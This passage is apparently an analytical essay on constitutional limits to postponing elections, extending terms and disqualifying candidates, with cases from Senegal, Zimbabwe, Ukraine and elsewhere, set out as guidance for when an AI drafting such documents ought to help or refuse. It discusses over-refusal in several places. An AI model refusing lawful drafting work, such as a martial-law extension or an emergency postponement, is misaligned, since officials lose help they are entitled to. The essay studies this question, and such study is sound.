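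The clause still supports an argument against such a decree, because if three-fifths of both houses, voting twice, may not abolish the periodic vote, a president acting alone certainly may not. Rosa's distinction between laws and amendments supports the same conclusion, since a decree faces the stricter test. A model does not need to resolve the dispute over "tending to abolish" to conclude that a decree cannot cancel an election result.

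An AI asked to help with a decree that keeps a defeated president in office should look first at the constitution's more specific articles, which apply more directly than its protection of the periodic vote. The president's term ends after four years, and under Article 77 the candidate with an absolute majority of valid votes is elected. Article 85 makes it an impeachable offence for a president to attack the free exercise of the other branches' powers or of political rights. Article 5 denies bail for armed action against the constitutional order and sets no time limit for prosecuting it.

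The request might not state its purpose so openly. Article 84 gives the president the power to decree a state of defence, so a ministry lawyer who asks for a template is asking for a lawful kind of document, and a model that refused every such request could not help draft a decree in a real emergency. The model can recognise the problem if the draft also sets aside the result of an election. But if the lawyer asks only for the template and adds the paragraph about the election later, the model could not have detected the problem, however it interpreted Article 60.

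## Do the guarantees forbid postponing an election or lengthening a term?

Brazil's constitution protects the periodic vote but lets Congress change the length of a term by amendment. Senegal's constitution protects the length of the president's term, and in 2024 that protection stopped a president from staying in office for most of another year.

### Senegal's late election

Senegalese President Macky Sall's term ran until 2 April 2024. Under Article 31 of the constitution, the presidential election must take place 30 to 45 days before the term expires, and Sall had called it for 25 February. On 3 February he revoked that call by decree. Soma (2024), in *Insurrection juridictionnelle au Sénégal*, quotes the constitutional law that the National Assembly passed two days later. The law made an exception to Article 31, moved the election to 15 December and kept Sall in office until a successor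 took over. ISS Africa reports that security forces removed opposition members from the chamber and that the Assembly held no debate.

The drafters did not change Article 27, which sets the president's term at five years. They changed a rule about the electoral calendar, which Article 103, the unamendable clause, does not mention. On a very literal reading, they revised nothing the clause protects.

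Opposition members and candidates challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, a court of seven judges, which annulled it on 15 February. According to SenePlus' *Le Conseil constitutionnel dit non au report* (2024), the judges found that the law would have extended Sall's term beyond five years by keeping him in office until a December election produced a successor, which Articles 27 and 103 together forbid. They also annulled the decree because it rested on the bill that became the law.

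By then it was too late to vote on 25 February, so the judges told the authorities to hold the election as soon as possible. Sall convened a national dialogue, which proposed voting on 2 June. According to the dialogue's report, published by 7infos (2024), there were only 35 days between the dialogue's opening session and the end of the term.

The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the June date in *Décision n° 6/E/2024* (2024), issued on 5 March. It reasoned that a president cannot schedule an election for after the term ends unless a text expressly allows it, and that nobody may lengthen or shorten the term to suit political circumstances, whatever the aim. It also noted that no event comparable to force majeure had prevented the election, which leaves open how it would have ruled after a real disaster.

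The next day, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 5/E/2024* (2024) granted a request from fifteen candidates and set the election for 31 March. Sall issued decrees choosing 24 March instead, and SenePlus' *Le Conseil constitutionnel officialise la date du 24 mars* (2024) reports that the judges confirmed the decrees. The opposition candidate Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the election and took office on 2 April.

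Senegal therefore voted four weeks late with the court's approval. The judges had been willing to wait until 31 March, two days before the term ended, even though that date fell outside the period in Article 31. They explained that the usual deadlines are meant for an electoral process that has run normally. The court based its decision on the entrenched length of the term and would have accepted any date within it.

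An AI with the constitution, the draft law and a calendar could have reached the same conclusion about 15 December and 2 June, but it might have wrongly predicted what the court would do. Soma recounts that, in rulings from 1998 to 2018, the Council had called the power to amend the constitution sovereign and had twice denied having any authority to review an amendment. SenePlus' *La justiciabilité incontestable de la loi constitutionnelle n° 04/2024*, written before the ruling, argued that earlier decisions left room for review when the length of the presidential term was at stake. But an AI that summarised the case law in January 2024 could easily have told an official that no court would intervene. That prediction would have been a poor reason to help, because Article 103 forbade the extension whether or not a court would enforce it.

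### Longer terms for sitting parliaments

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in 1951 in the *Südweststaat* case, its first major judgment. The federal parliament was planning to merge three southwestern states. The parliaments of two of them, Baden and Württemberg-Hohenzollern, were near the end of their terms, and a federal statute extended those terms to avoid electing new parliaments that would soon disappear. The extension was short and the reason was sensible, but the court declared the statute void. It held that democracy requires both that a parliament exist and that voters keep their right to vote unless the constitution provides a way to take it away.

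The judgment concerned a federal statute that interfered with state constitutions, so the court did not decide whether the Bundestag could amend the Basic Law to lengthen its own term. Most German constitutional lawyers think it could do so for future parliaments but not for the sitting one.

In December 2017, Uganda's parliament amended the constitution to lengthen its own term from five years to seven, starting with the members then in office. The constitution already allowed parliament to extend its term if war or an emergency prevented an election, but only by six months at a time. In July 2018, all five judges of the Constitutional Court struck down the longer term. They relied partly on Article 1, which gives the people the right to choose who governs them through regular, free and fair elections, and which parliament cannot amend without a referendum.

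The same amendment removed the age limit of 75 for presidential candidates. That limit would have prevented President Yoweri Museveni from running in 2021. Four of the five judges upheld its removal. The ruling kept the elections on schedule but did much less to limit the president's time in power, since Museveni ran and won.

General principles don't always prevent a postponement. In November 2024, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld a law that postponed provincial elections in New Caledonia for a second time, after serious unrest there. In *Décision n° 2024-872 DC* (2024), the court accepted that legislators may exceptionally change the length of a term in the general interest, provided they respect constitutional principles such as the right to vote. It would not ask whether parliament could have achieved its aim another way unless the chosen means were clearly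 unsuitable. French law requires elections at reasonable intervals, but no unamendable clause fixes the length of a provincial term.

### How governments have got around the guarantees

Article 220 of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's constitution bars amendments to the length and number of presidential terms. Joseph Kabila's second and last term ended in December 2016. Nobody amended the constitution, but the country did not vote until 30 December 2018. The electoral commission said it needed more time to register voters. The Constitutional Court had ruled in May 2016 that Kabila could stay because Article 70 keeps an outgoing president in office until the elected successor takes over.

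Sall had asked Senegal's judges about an almost identical sentence in Article 36 of their constitution. They replied that it covers the ordinary handover after an election and does not apply if no election has taken place before the term ends. In that case, they ruled, the president of the National Assembly would take over temporarily. Under the Congolese court's reading, a president could gain more time in office by failing to hold an election. The Senegalese reading removed that incentive.

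It would also have been hard for an AI to prevent the Congolese delay by refusing to help, because much of it came from officials doing their work slowly or not at all. The requests a model might receive, such as for a revised registration timetable or a budget for new equipment, would often be legitimate. A request for a memo arguing that Article 70 lets the president stay in office would be a clearer warning sign, although Kabila's lawyers could have cited a court ruling in support.

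Sri Lanka's government extended parliament's term by following the constitution, which allowed a term longer than six years with a two-thirds vote in parliament and a referendum. President J. R. Jayewardene's party had won about five-sixths of the seats in 1977, but it would almost certainly have lost its two-thirds majority at the next election under a new proportional voting system. In December 1982, during a state of emergency, about 55% of voters agreed to keep the existing parliament for another six years. Its members stayed until the end of 1988.

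A referendum like this lets people vote on whether to hold an election, but not choose a different party. The extension still satisfied the constitution's special procedure, so an AI that refused to help draft the amendment would have needed another ground, such as the Covenant's requirement of genuine periodic elections or the conditions under which the campaign took place.

Togo's rulers moved most of the president's powers to a new office instead of lengthening the presidential term. Article 59 of the old constitution provided for direct presidential elections and limited a president to two five-year terms, and only a referendum could change it. In 2024 the Togolese parliament adopted a new constitution without a referendum. CDD West Africa's *Togo's Constitutional Conflict* (2024) reports that the new constitution lets parliament elect the president and gives nearly all of the president's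 powers to a new president of the council of ministers. That official comes from the majority party or coalition and has no term limit. The opposition objected that the legislators' terms had expired on 31 December 2023, before they approved the change.

Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took the new post in May 2025. Many democracies let parliament choose the head of government, so a model would have no general reason to refuse to compare parliamentary systems or draft such a constitution. In Togo, though, it could have read in Article 59 that ending direct presidential elections required a referendum, and it could have asked when the government planned to hold one.

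### Zimbabwe's seven-year term

President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe won elections in 2018 and 2023, and the two-term limit required him to leave office in 2028. On 7 July 2026 he signed Constitution Amendment No. 3. It lengthens the terms of the president and parliament from five years to seven, including for current officeholders, and has parliament elect future presidents, according to allAfrica's *Mnangagwa Signs CAB3 Into Law* (2026). The next elections therefore move from 2028 to 2030. The National Assembly passed the amendment by 226 votes to 41, according to ZimLive (2026), and the Senate had approved it by 75 to 4.

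Under section 328(7) of Zimbabwe's constitution, if an amendment to a term-limit provision lets people hold an office for longer, it does not apply to anyone who held that office before the amendment. Nyathi (2026), in *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power*, explains that parliament could change section 328 itself only with the voters' approval in a referendum. The drafters of the term extension left section 328 unchanged and instead added a clause applying the longer term to the current president "notwithstanding section 328(7)".

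The government has mainly argued that lengthening a term does not change a term limit. The justice minister points out that a president may still serve only two terms. Other defenders, quoted in Mbofana's *Constitutional amendments, lies, and the power grab* (2026), argue that the new term "runs with the life of Parliament, not with any individual". This argument has some basis, because the constitution ties the president's term to parliament's, so lengthening only one would be awkward.

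The definition in section 328(1), which Mbofana (2026) quotes in *The Constitutional Court now needs to uphold and protect Zimbabwe’s supreme law*, seriously weakens that argument. It describes a term-limit provision as one that "limits the length of time" a person may hold public office, and does not mention the number of terms. Two five-year terms allow ten years in office, while a five-year term followed by a seven-year term allows twelve. If only the number of terms counted, parliament could give a sitting president a thirty-year term without changing the limit.

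The Constitutional Court has read section 328(7) narrowly before. In 2021 it allowed Chief Justice Luke Malaba to stay past the old retirement age of 70 after parliament amended the rules. It reasoned that an age limit is not a term limit. That ruling does not settle the present dispute, because a presidential term lasts a fixed number of years, unlike the period before a judge's retirement.

The word "notwithstanding" also weakens the government's position. Lawyers sometimes add it as a precaution, but drafters who felt sure that section 328(7) did not apply would have had little need to override it. Parliament's lawyers apparently relied on the override at a hearing in November. Lovemore Madhuku, a lawyer for the challengers, told reporters that parliament did not deny what section 328 required but argued that the new clause had overridden it, according to allAfrica's *Constitutional Court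 Reserves Judgment in Challenges to Mnangagwa's Term Extension* (2026). Nyathi considers such an override to be, in effect, an amendment of section 328. This seems right, because the referendum requirement gives no protection if parliament can set it aside just by naming it.

The court has not yet decided. In June 2026 it dismissed earlier challenges to the bill as defective and not properly before it, according to allAfrica's *Constitutional Court Throws Out War Veterans' Challenge to Mnangagwa Term Extension Bill* (2026). On 18 November it heard two challenges to the Act and reserved judgment. One concerns the extension for current office holders, and the other ten provisions that parliament allegedly added without public consultation.

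A week later the court postponed two more cases, according to The Zimbabwean's *Constitutional Court postpones MDC, war veterans’ CAB3 challenges* (2026). The challengers in those cases argue that ending direct presidential elections also requires a referendum. Zamchiya's *An early window into today’s Con Court* (2026) lists two further cases that await permission to go directly to the court.

An AI asked to draft the override clause would have had good grounds to refuse, because the draft names the protection it is meant to defeat. Requests made after the signing are harder to judge, because the Act is in force unless the court strikes it down. An electoral official who wants a budget for 2030 is doing ordinary work, and an AI could help with the budget and mention the pending cases.

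### An election that came too early

Guarantees of fixed terms can also stop officials from leaving early. In 2016, Senegal's Constitutional Council prevented Sall from shortening his term. In 2009, the Czech Constitutional Court cancelled an early election that nearly every politician wanted.

The Czech government had lost a confidence vote that March. The constitution offered only a slow route to an early election, so parliament passed a one-off constitutional act that shortened its own term and allowed a vote in October instead of the following May. The act passed by 172 to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the Senate (Suteu 2024, *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*). Parliament had used the same method in 1998, and nobody had challenged it.

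This time Miloš Melčák, a member of parliament who would have lost several months of his term, went to court. He argued that voters had elected him for four years and that parliament could not change the rules mid-term. The court agreed that the act violated the unamendable requirements of a democratic state under the rule of law. It reasoned that a constitutional amendment should set a general rule, but this one dealt with a single election and was constitutional only in form. The judges also compared the danger of such acts to the destruction of the Weimar Republic by legal means.

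Suteu finds that comparison exaggerated. The prime minister, the president and large majorities in both houses supported the early election, and the members who voted for it were shortening their own terms. A parliament that shortens its term is much less likely to be abusing its power than one that extends it. The ruling also hurt the Social Democrats, who had led the polls but lost support before the election took place in May 2010.

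The Czech court was reasonable to worry about one-off exceptions, since Senegal's law of February 2024 was also one. The Czech parliament met that concern within weeks by adopting a general rule that lets the lower house dissolve itself by a three-fifths vote. But an AI that had anticipated the court's reasoning would have relied on a clause meant to protect democracy to refuse to help bring an election forward.

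### Which wording gives an AI an answer?

Senegal's wording works best because a model can test a decree, statute or amendment equally easily against the end of the term. The wording also avoids over-refusal, because a short delay within the term passes the test. The model still has to check whether the constitution allows an exception for war or emergency.

A ban on extensions that benefit people already in office, like Zimbabwe's, is nearly as useful. Zimbabwe's wording is weaker because it uses the phrase "term limit", which many people take to mean the number of terms rather than their length. Senegal and the DR Congo avoid this ambiguity by protecting both.

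If extending a term requires a referendum, a model can ask whether voters approved the extension, but the requirement allows it if they did, as in Sri Lanka. Words such as "periodic", "regular" and "democratic" are much less definite. German judges used the principle of democracy to stop parliaments from extending their own terms, and Czech judges used a similar principle to stop a parliament from shortening its term.

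Even the best-worded guarantee needs to be read together with any clause that keeps a president in office until a successor takes office. If an official relies on such a clause, the model should check whether the election has already taken place.

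## When is an emergency delay lawful, and can it be told from a pretext?

When Senegal's judges refused to let the 2024 election be held after the president's term ended, they noted that no disaster had prevented the vote. Disasters can prevent a vote, and a model that treated every delay beyond a term as forbidden would refuse to help a government whose polling stations were flooded. But if the model accepted every claimed emergency, it would also help governments that use one as a pretext.

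### Seven reasons an election might not take place

James and Alihodzic, in *When is it democratic to postpone an election?* (2020), sort missed elections by who stopped them, why and when.

| Type | Usual reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A power grab | Lesotho's military rulers held no elections from 1986 to 1993 |
| Crisis postponement | Stalemate, constitutional crisis or violence | Egypt, 2013, after a court overrode the decree calling the election |
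| Transitional postponement | Democratic reforms have to come first | Nepal, 2007, which lacked the necessary laws |
| Technical delay | Officials are not ready | Nigeria, 2019, by one week, five hours before polls opened |
| Death of a candidate | Voters would lose a choice | Tipperary, Ireland, 2020 |
| Humanitarian postponement | Voting would endanger lives | Papua New Guinea, 2019, after a volcano erupted |
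| Annulment | A court or ruler throws out the result | Malawi's 2019 presidential election |

A real case may fit more than one type. A power grab and a humanitarian postponement could use identical decrees, because they differ mostly in motive. James and Alihodzic suggest some outward signs of the difference. They think a postponement is justified on humanitarian grounds only for as long as officials need to make an election workable, since otherwise leaders would have a reason to make the emergency worse. They consider a delay closer to a cancellation if the government knew about the threat, failed to prepare and then postponed late, and if party interests also played a part.

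They defend delay both to save lives and because they think a vote held in a disaster can be a bad election, since people can't debate, campaign or vote on equal terms and officials can't run the vote properly. In early 2020, for example, Polish opposition parties could not canvass, while President Andrzej Duda appeared on television at hospitals and border checkpoints and rose in opinion polls. Turnout in national elections held during the first months of the pandemic fell by an average of about six percentage points. That average is weak evidence of the virus's effect, since an opposition boycott contributed to the fall in Guinea. Turnout rose in South Korea, which provided masks, gloves and extra early voting.

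Delay has its own dangers, which James and Alihodzic call the "postponement paradox". Fixed dates give losing parties a reason to wait for the next election instead of turning to violence, and a postponement weakens that assurance, especially in presidential systems. Postponement also lets incumbents choose a date that suits them. Even a delay made in good faith can hurt weaker candidates. When London's 2020 mayoral election was moved to 2021, a prominent independent withdrew because another year of campaigning would have cost too much.

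James and Alihodzic conclude that how a government decides whether to postpone an election may matter more than what it decides. They also want postponements judged by democratic theory, because a law may itself be undemocratic. Courts and election officials could try to apply that standard, but it would be difficult for a model to do so, because it would have to predict turnout, campaign conditions and public trust from a request for a draft bill.

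### What happened during the pandemic

By June 2020, 57 countries and five territories had postponed elections because of COVID-19, according to *Legal Considerations When Delaying or Adapting Elections* (Ellena 2020), a paper for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which advises on running elections. James and Alihodzic counted at least 69 countries and territories that had done so by August.

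*When Elections Wait* (Lee, 2024) examined 311 national and local elections and referendums that 156 countries and territories had scheduled for the first two years of the pandemic. Governments postponed 109 of them, or 35%. They were less likely to postpone national elections than local ones, by-elections and special votes such as referendums. Delay was more common where the virus was spreading faster and lockdown rules were stricter, and less common where countries had more hospital beds and tested more widely. Oddly, postponements were less common when there were more new cases a month before the vote. This may be partly because Lee did not know exactly when most governments made their decisions.

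Lee also found that institutional constraints made little difference, but the study did not test whether constitutional guarantees work. Its index measures how many branches of government can block a policy and whether the same party controls them. It does not record whether a constitution fixes the date of an election or the length of a term. The study is also observational, and Lee warns against reading the results as causal.

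None of this research shows how many of the delays were pretexts, but the pattern of infections, hospital beds and lockdowns suggests that many were made for public health reasons. A model that refused all help with postponements in 2020 would therefore have rejected much legitimate work.

International law allows such delays under certain conditions. Article 4 of the Covenant requires a threat to the life of the nation and an official proclamation of emergency. Drawing on the UN Human Rights Committee's guidance, Ellena adds that the measures must be proportional, non-discriminatory, temporary, and limited to the territory and activities the problem requires. A state that meets these conditions must still follow its own constitution, which may be stricter.

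### A constitution with no exception

The Central African Republic was due to hold presidential and legislative elections between December 2020 and March 2021. Its 2016 constitution barred amendments to the presidential term and had no rule for an emergency that made voting impossible. In April 2020, legislators from the majority party proposed adding one.

As Vohito explains, the amendment's sponsors aimed to change Articles 36 and 68, which set the periods in which elections had to take place. The amendment would have recognised *force majeure*, an event beyond anyone's control that makes a legal duty impossible to carry out. If such an event delayed an election, the president and legislators would have stayed in office for an extra period, which the Constitutional Court would have set and supervised. The sponsors said they wanted to avoid suspending the constitution or setting up a transitional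 government. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members supported the proposal, and the cabinet endorsed it on 15 May.

The court's role was a real safeguard, since the president could not choose the length of the extension. But critics pointed out that the government had imposed lockdowns and curfews without declaring the state of emergency that the constitution provided for, and had turned to the constitution only when its own time in office was at stake. They also feared that any government that wanted to stay in power could use a term as broad as *force majeure*.

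On 5 June the court rejected the amendment because the sponsors had collected signatures informally instead of holding the joint-session vote that the constitution required. It also held that "constitutional locks" prevented any amendment to the number or length of presidential terms. The sponsors had tried to change only the election timetable, but the court considered the effect on the president's term, as Senegal's judges did four years later.

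The court accepted that a delay might still become necessary. It recommended that the government consult parties, state institutions and civil society groups to find a one-off "consensual solution", which the court would then review. Vohito argues that this gave the government a reason to let the talks drag on, because it would stay in place if they failed. A neutral body in charge of the talks would have reduced that incentive. Vohito also argues that drafters of unamendable term limits should include an emergency exception, so that nobody has to invent one during a crisis.

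The presidential election took place on 27 December 2020, within the deadline. Rebels had launched an offensive that month, and many polling stations never opened, so the constitution's protection of the election date could not ensure that people were able to vote.

### An honest request that failed

South Africa's Constitutional Court faced a more sympathetic request in 2021, when the Electoral Commission asked to hold municipal elections after the constitutional deadline because of the pandemic. The constitution limits a municipal council's term to five years and requires an election within 90 days of the term's end, which set a deadline of early November. The commission had asked Dikgang Moseneke, a retired deputy chief justice, whether an October election could be free and fair during the pandemic. He thought this unlikely and recommended voting by the end of February 2022, when more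 people would have been able to get vaccinated.

In September the court refused, because the majority would not authorise a departure from the constitution while the commission could still hold a vote in time. South Africans voted on 1 November. Turnout among registered voters fell to about 46%, from 58% in 2016, though the pandemic was probably only one cause.

Very little about this request looked like a pretext. An independent commission made it, on a retired judge's advice, and proposed a delay of about four months with a firm end date. Still, a delay with a new timetable could have helped the governing African National Congress, which had missed the deadline for registering candidates in dozens of municipalities.

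An AI could properly have helped the commission write its application, because asking a court for permission is lawful even if the court says no. But the five-year limit and the 90-day deadline would have given the AI a clear reason to refuse to write a notice announcing a February election without that permission.

### Ukraine under martial law

Ukraine last elected a president and a parliament in 2019. It has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and a 2015 statute forbids presidential, parliamentary and local elections under martial law.

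Ukraine's constitution supports delaying elections under martial law more clearly for parliament than for the president. If parliament's term ends during martial law, Article 83 extends it until a newly elected parliament meets after martial law is over. The constitution has no such article for the president. Article 103 sets a five-year term, and President Volodymyr Zelensky's fifth year ended in May 2024. The main argument for his staying in office is Article 108, under which a president serves until the next elected president takes office.

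Critics of Zelensky's position argue that the drafters of Ukraine's constitution extended parliament's term in wartime and could have done the same for the president, so the speaker of parliament should have taken over in 2024. Defenders reply that Article 108 keeps a president in office until an elected successor is sworn in, with no exception for when the law forbids an election. Congolese judges used a similar clause to keep Joseph Kabila in office, but Senegal's judges refused to read theirs that way.

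The defenders probably have the better argument. The ban on wartime elections was already law when Zelensky took office, Russia's invasion is plainly real, and the constitution cannot be amended under martial law, so parliament could not have added the missing sentence. But the text does have a gap, and a lawyer could argue the other side in good faith.

The practical dispute sharpened in August 2026, when the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov called for a wartime election. *Поручение Зеленского* (Воробьева, 2026) reports his claim that 60 to 70% of the necessary legislation already existed. Zelensky answered that elections would be "a tsunami for the country", according to New Vision's *Zelensky rejects wartime elections, says would 'split' Ukraine* (2026). The article also reports that most people still supported the suspension. *Zelensky Says He’ll Hold Elections If Putin Agrees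 to a 60-Day Ceasefire* (DeCamp, 2026), on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, instead describes growing calls within Ukraine for a vote.

In October, after US President Donald Trump called for a presidential election, Zelensky offered to change Ukraine's election law and arrange security during a 60-day ceasefire if Russia agreed to one, as China Daily's *Zelensky says ready to run in wartime elections* (2026) reported. Russia rejected the ceasefire and offered only to halt strikes on election day, according to Ракурс's *В России отклонили предложение перемирия на 60 дней для проведения выборов*. Candidates would have had to campaign, and officials to prepare polling stations, under bombardment.

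On 26 October Ukraine's parliament extended martial law until 29 January 2027, with 293 votes in favour (Центр журналистских расследований, *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней*, 2026). It was the 21st extension (NEWSru.co.il, *Верховная рада в 21-й раз продлила военное положение в Украине*, 2026). Each extension lasts a limited time, but none sets an election date, and each keeps in office the president who proposes it and the members who approve it.

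James and Alihodzic classify wartime delays as crisis postponements, and they expect officials to use a long emergency to prepare other ways of voting. In Ukraine, early or postal voting would do little for people in occupied territory or soldiers at the front. But parliament could write the election law without waiting for a ceasefire, so slow progress on it is harder to excuse than the delay itself. Olha Aivazovska, head of the election monitor OPORA, said in July that the bill for the first post-war elections was 65% ready but that the working group had met only once since April, according to LB.ua's *Ольга Айвазовська* (2026).

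A parliamentary aide may lawfully ask an AI to draft the next 90-day extension. An AI that only compared the election calendar with the end of the president's term would wrongly refuse. The AI would do better to help, and to explain the dispute over Article 108 if the aide asks about the president's mandate.

### What a model can check

South Africa's commission had a good reason to seek a delay, but the constitution did not allow it. Ukraine's law does allow a delay, and the people who renew it stay in power as a result. Whether a delay is lawful is therefore a separate question from whether it is a pretext. A model should start with the law, since it can usually read the text.

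**A new date** is the easiest sign to check. When the pandemic prevented Uruguay's local elections in May 2020, parliament let the Electoral Court choose a new date, but only for those elections and no later than 4 October. Ellena reports that the law passed almost unanimously and that the court chose 27 September. Hungary's parliament ruled out elections and referendums until the end of a state of emergency that had no fixed limit. If a draft has no new date, a model can point this out and offer to add one. Ukraine's case shows that a missing date does not prove bad faith, because Ukraine does not control when Russia will stop attacking.

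A model can compare the draft with the constitution to check whether the right body is acting. In New Zealand, for example, a minister could not postpone a general election beyond the legal deadline by order, because that requires a special majority. The model can also check from the draft whether the people deciding would keep their own jobs. But the draft may not reveal who is really in charge, since a president can control a legally independent electoral commission.

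**Time gained by incumbents.** A model can work out from the dates how much longer officials would stay in office, but whether the extra time helps the governing party is harder to judge. For that, it would need polls, economic forecasts and some knowledge of the opposition's finances. In Britain, councillors whose elections moved from 2020 to 2021 served an extra year, but Parliament shortened the next term from four years to three so that the normal cycle could resume. Where voting is delayed can matter too. Kyrgyzstan postponed local elections only in areas under a state of emergency, which may have been proportionate, but Ellena warns that a government could use the same method to delay voting in opposition strongholds.

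**Agreement from opponents.** A record of the vote gives some evidence that opponents agreed to a delay, as it did for Brazil's short delay in 2020. But a large majority means little if opposition members are in prison, have boycotted the session or, as in Senegal, have been removed from the chamber. An official may also call talks inclusive when the main opponents were never invited. Ethiopia held public hearings on its postponed 2020 election, but the leaders of the Tigray region rejected the outcome and held their own vote that September. The dispute over the election was one of the causes of the war that broke out in November.

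A model can check whether a court has the power to hear a challenge to the delay, and whether the draft tries to remove that power. It can't tell from the constitution whether the judges are free to rule against the government. Danièle Darlan presided over the Central African court when it rejected the 2020 amendment. In 2022, after the court blocked an attempt to draft a new constitution, the country's president removed her from office.

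The emergency is usually the hardest thing to verify. A model can look for news of a flood or an official proclamation, but it will often have to guess whether voting is still possible in a particular district, or will be in three months. Moseneke and the South African judges had far more evidence than a model would, and they still reached different conclusions about when the election should be held.

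Suppose the ministry adviser who wants to move the general election from October to the following August says that floods have destroyed hundreds of polling stations. The model can check the constitution for an emergency exception, confirm that the floods happened and see that the bill keeps current members in office for ten more months. It can also ask why repairs or temporary polling stations would take that long. If the adviser replies that the roads won't reopen until summer, the model may be unable to check whether that is true.

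## Do the guarantees forbid disqualifying opponents?

A government that cannot delay an election may still be able to keep its strongest opponent off the ballot. The election takes place on time and in secret, and every adult can vote, so most of the guarantees do not cover the disqualification.

The entrenched clauses mostly protect how and when voters choose their leaders. Rules about who may stand for office tend to appear in less protected articles, which set age and citizenship requirements, and in electoral statutes, which a legislature can change with an ordinary majority. Portugal's clause on democratic opposition is an exception. Article 25 of the Covenant also protects the right to be elected, but allows reasonable restrictions on it.

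Senegal's Constitutional Council, which saved the 2024 election date, had excluded two leading candidates less than a month earlier. Its final list of twenty candidates, published on 20 January, left out Ousmane Sonko, the best-known opposition leader, and Karim Wade, a former minister whose father had been president. Sonko had received a six-month suspended sentence for defaming a minister. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction on 4 January, and the Council ruled that it made him ineligible for five years. Wade failed the constitution's requirement that a president hold only Senegalese nationality. He had given up his French nationality, but France issued the decree releasing him from it in January, after he had sworn that he was exclusively Senegalese.

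Both exclusions applied a written rule, and neither conflicted with Article 103, the unamendable clause that later stopped the president from extending his term. They also contributed to the attempted delay. Wade's party accused two of the Council's judges of corruption, the National Assembly opened an inquiry, and President Sall cited the conflict between the Council and the Assembly when he called off the February vote. Sonko's party turned to Bassirou Diomaye Faye, which gave Sonko's supporters someone to vote for, and Faye won. He had been in jail awaiting trial and could run only because no court had yet convicted him.

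### When protecting democracy means excluding someone

Militant democracy is the idea that a democracy may restrict the political rights of people who would use them to destroy it. Karl Loewenstein, a German political scientist who had emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power, introduced the term in 1937. Suteu's *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* argues that eternity clauses and party bans share this reasoning. A party ban stops an anti-democratic party from building the majority that an eternity clause is meant to restrain. An official can therefore cite the entrenched principle of democracy to justify removing a party from the ballot, though the party can cite the same principle to stay on it.

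Germany's Basic Law lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The court banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. It examined their internal structure, public actions and statements, but did not require any sign that they might succeed. The Communists had won only 2.2% of the vote in 1953.

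The court added that requirement in 2017, in a case about the neo-Nazi National Democratic Party (NPD). It found the party's aims anti-constitutional but refused to ban it, because a ban now requires "specific weighty indications" that the party could achieve those aims. Suteu points out that the court did not explain how many seats a party needs, or how close to power it must be, before it is dangerous enough to ban.

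Small parties are unlikely to be banned under this test, but a ban becomes easier to justify as a party gains support. A model therefore can't treat the target's popularity as proof that a request is abusive. The far-right Alternative for Germany came second in the 2025 federal election, so a case against it would depend mostly on the party's aims, since its potential to achieve them is obvious.

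In the 2017 judgment, the court also distinguished the grounds for banning a party from the principles protected by the eternity clause. The clause protects the republic and the federal system, but the court observed that a free democracy can also be a constitutional monarchy or a centralised state. A German party may therefore campaign for a constitutional monarchy, even though parliament could not amend the Basic Law to create one. An AI that treated opposition to any unamendable principle as grounds for a ban would help to ban parties that German law permits.

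After the ruling, German legislators amended the constitution so that the court could withdraw state funding from parties like the NPD. In 2024 the court withdrew funding from the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. Some lawyers argue that the amendment violates the unamendable principle of democracy because it treats parties unequally.

Turkey has banned parties much more often. Suteu cites one study that counted 27 bans between 1961 and 2019, and another in which Turkey accounted for 16 of the 52 bans in Europe from 1983 to 2015. The Turkish Constitutional Court banned the People's Labour Party, which promoted Kurdish political and cultural rights, as a threat to the indivisible unity of the state. In 1998 it banned the Welfare Party, an Islamist party that had recently led the government, for violating secularism. Turkey's constitution makes both principles unamendable.

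The European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban on the Welfare Party. It treated the party's time in government as a further reason to intervene, because a party in power is better able to carry out its plans. Suteu objects that the party had taken no steps to implement an Islamist agenda. She also thinks the Turkish and European rulings helped weaken multi-party democracy in the long run. The party's successor, the AKP, has governed since 2002.

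Turkey also kept parties out of parliament without banning them. After the 1980 coup, the generals introduced a rule that a party needed 10% of the national vote to win seats, which applied until 2022. In 2002, about 46% of votes went to parties that fell short, and the AKP took about two-thirds of the seats with 34% of the vote. Many democracies have lower thresholds, so a request to draft one would look routine.

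Israel excluded a list of candidates before any statute allowed it. In 1965 the Central Elections Committee rejected the Socialist List, a mainly Arab group, because it did not accept Israel as a Jewish state. The list replied that it was challenging the state's Jewish character and not its democracy. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Yeredor*, and judges in the majority cited the fall of the Weimar Republic.

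In 1985 the Knesset added written grounds for disqualification to a Basic Law, including incitement to racism and denial that Israel exists as the state of the Jewish people. Kach, an extreme anti-Arab party, was barred from the 1988 election because of its racism. Later judges treated *Yeredor* as an extreme measure, and Suteu reports that no party has been banned for denying the state's Jewish character since 1965. But some scholars believe the rule still shapes politics, because the Knesset also writes Israel's Basic Laws. Excluding people who reject the definition of the state makes it harder to propose changing that definition.

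Party bans show that an entrenched commitment to democracy doesn't forbid all exclusion, and sometimes supports it. An AI needs more specific rules about the permitted grounds and who may decide. In Germany, for example, only the Constitutional Court may ban a party, so an interior ministry official who requests a decree dissolving one is asking for something the ministry has no power to issue. Helping with the government's application to the court is different, because the court would hear the party's defence before deciding.

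### Who may bar a candidate?

Most bans on individual candidates are based on alleged misconduct, not on the candidate's ideas. The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among states in the Americas, lists the grounds on which a law may restrict political rights, including age, nationality, residence and "sentencing by a competent court in criminal proceedings".

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied that list strictly in *López Mendoza v Venezuela* (2011). Leopoldo López was an opposition politician and the former mayor of Chacao, part of Caracas. Venezuela's comptroller general, who audits public spending, had barred him from public office for three years over a donation from the state oil company, his former employer, and for six years over his handling of the municipal budget. These bans kept him out of the 2008 local elections, although no criminal court had convicted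 him.

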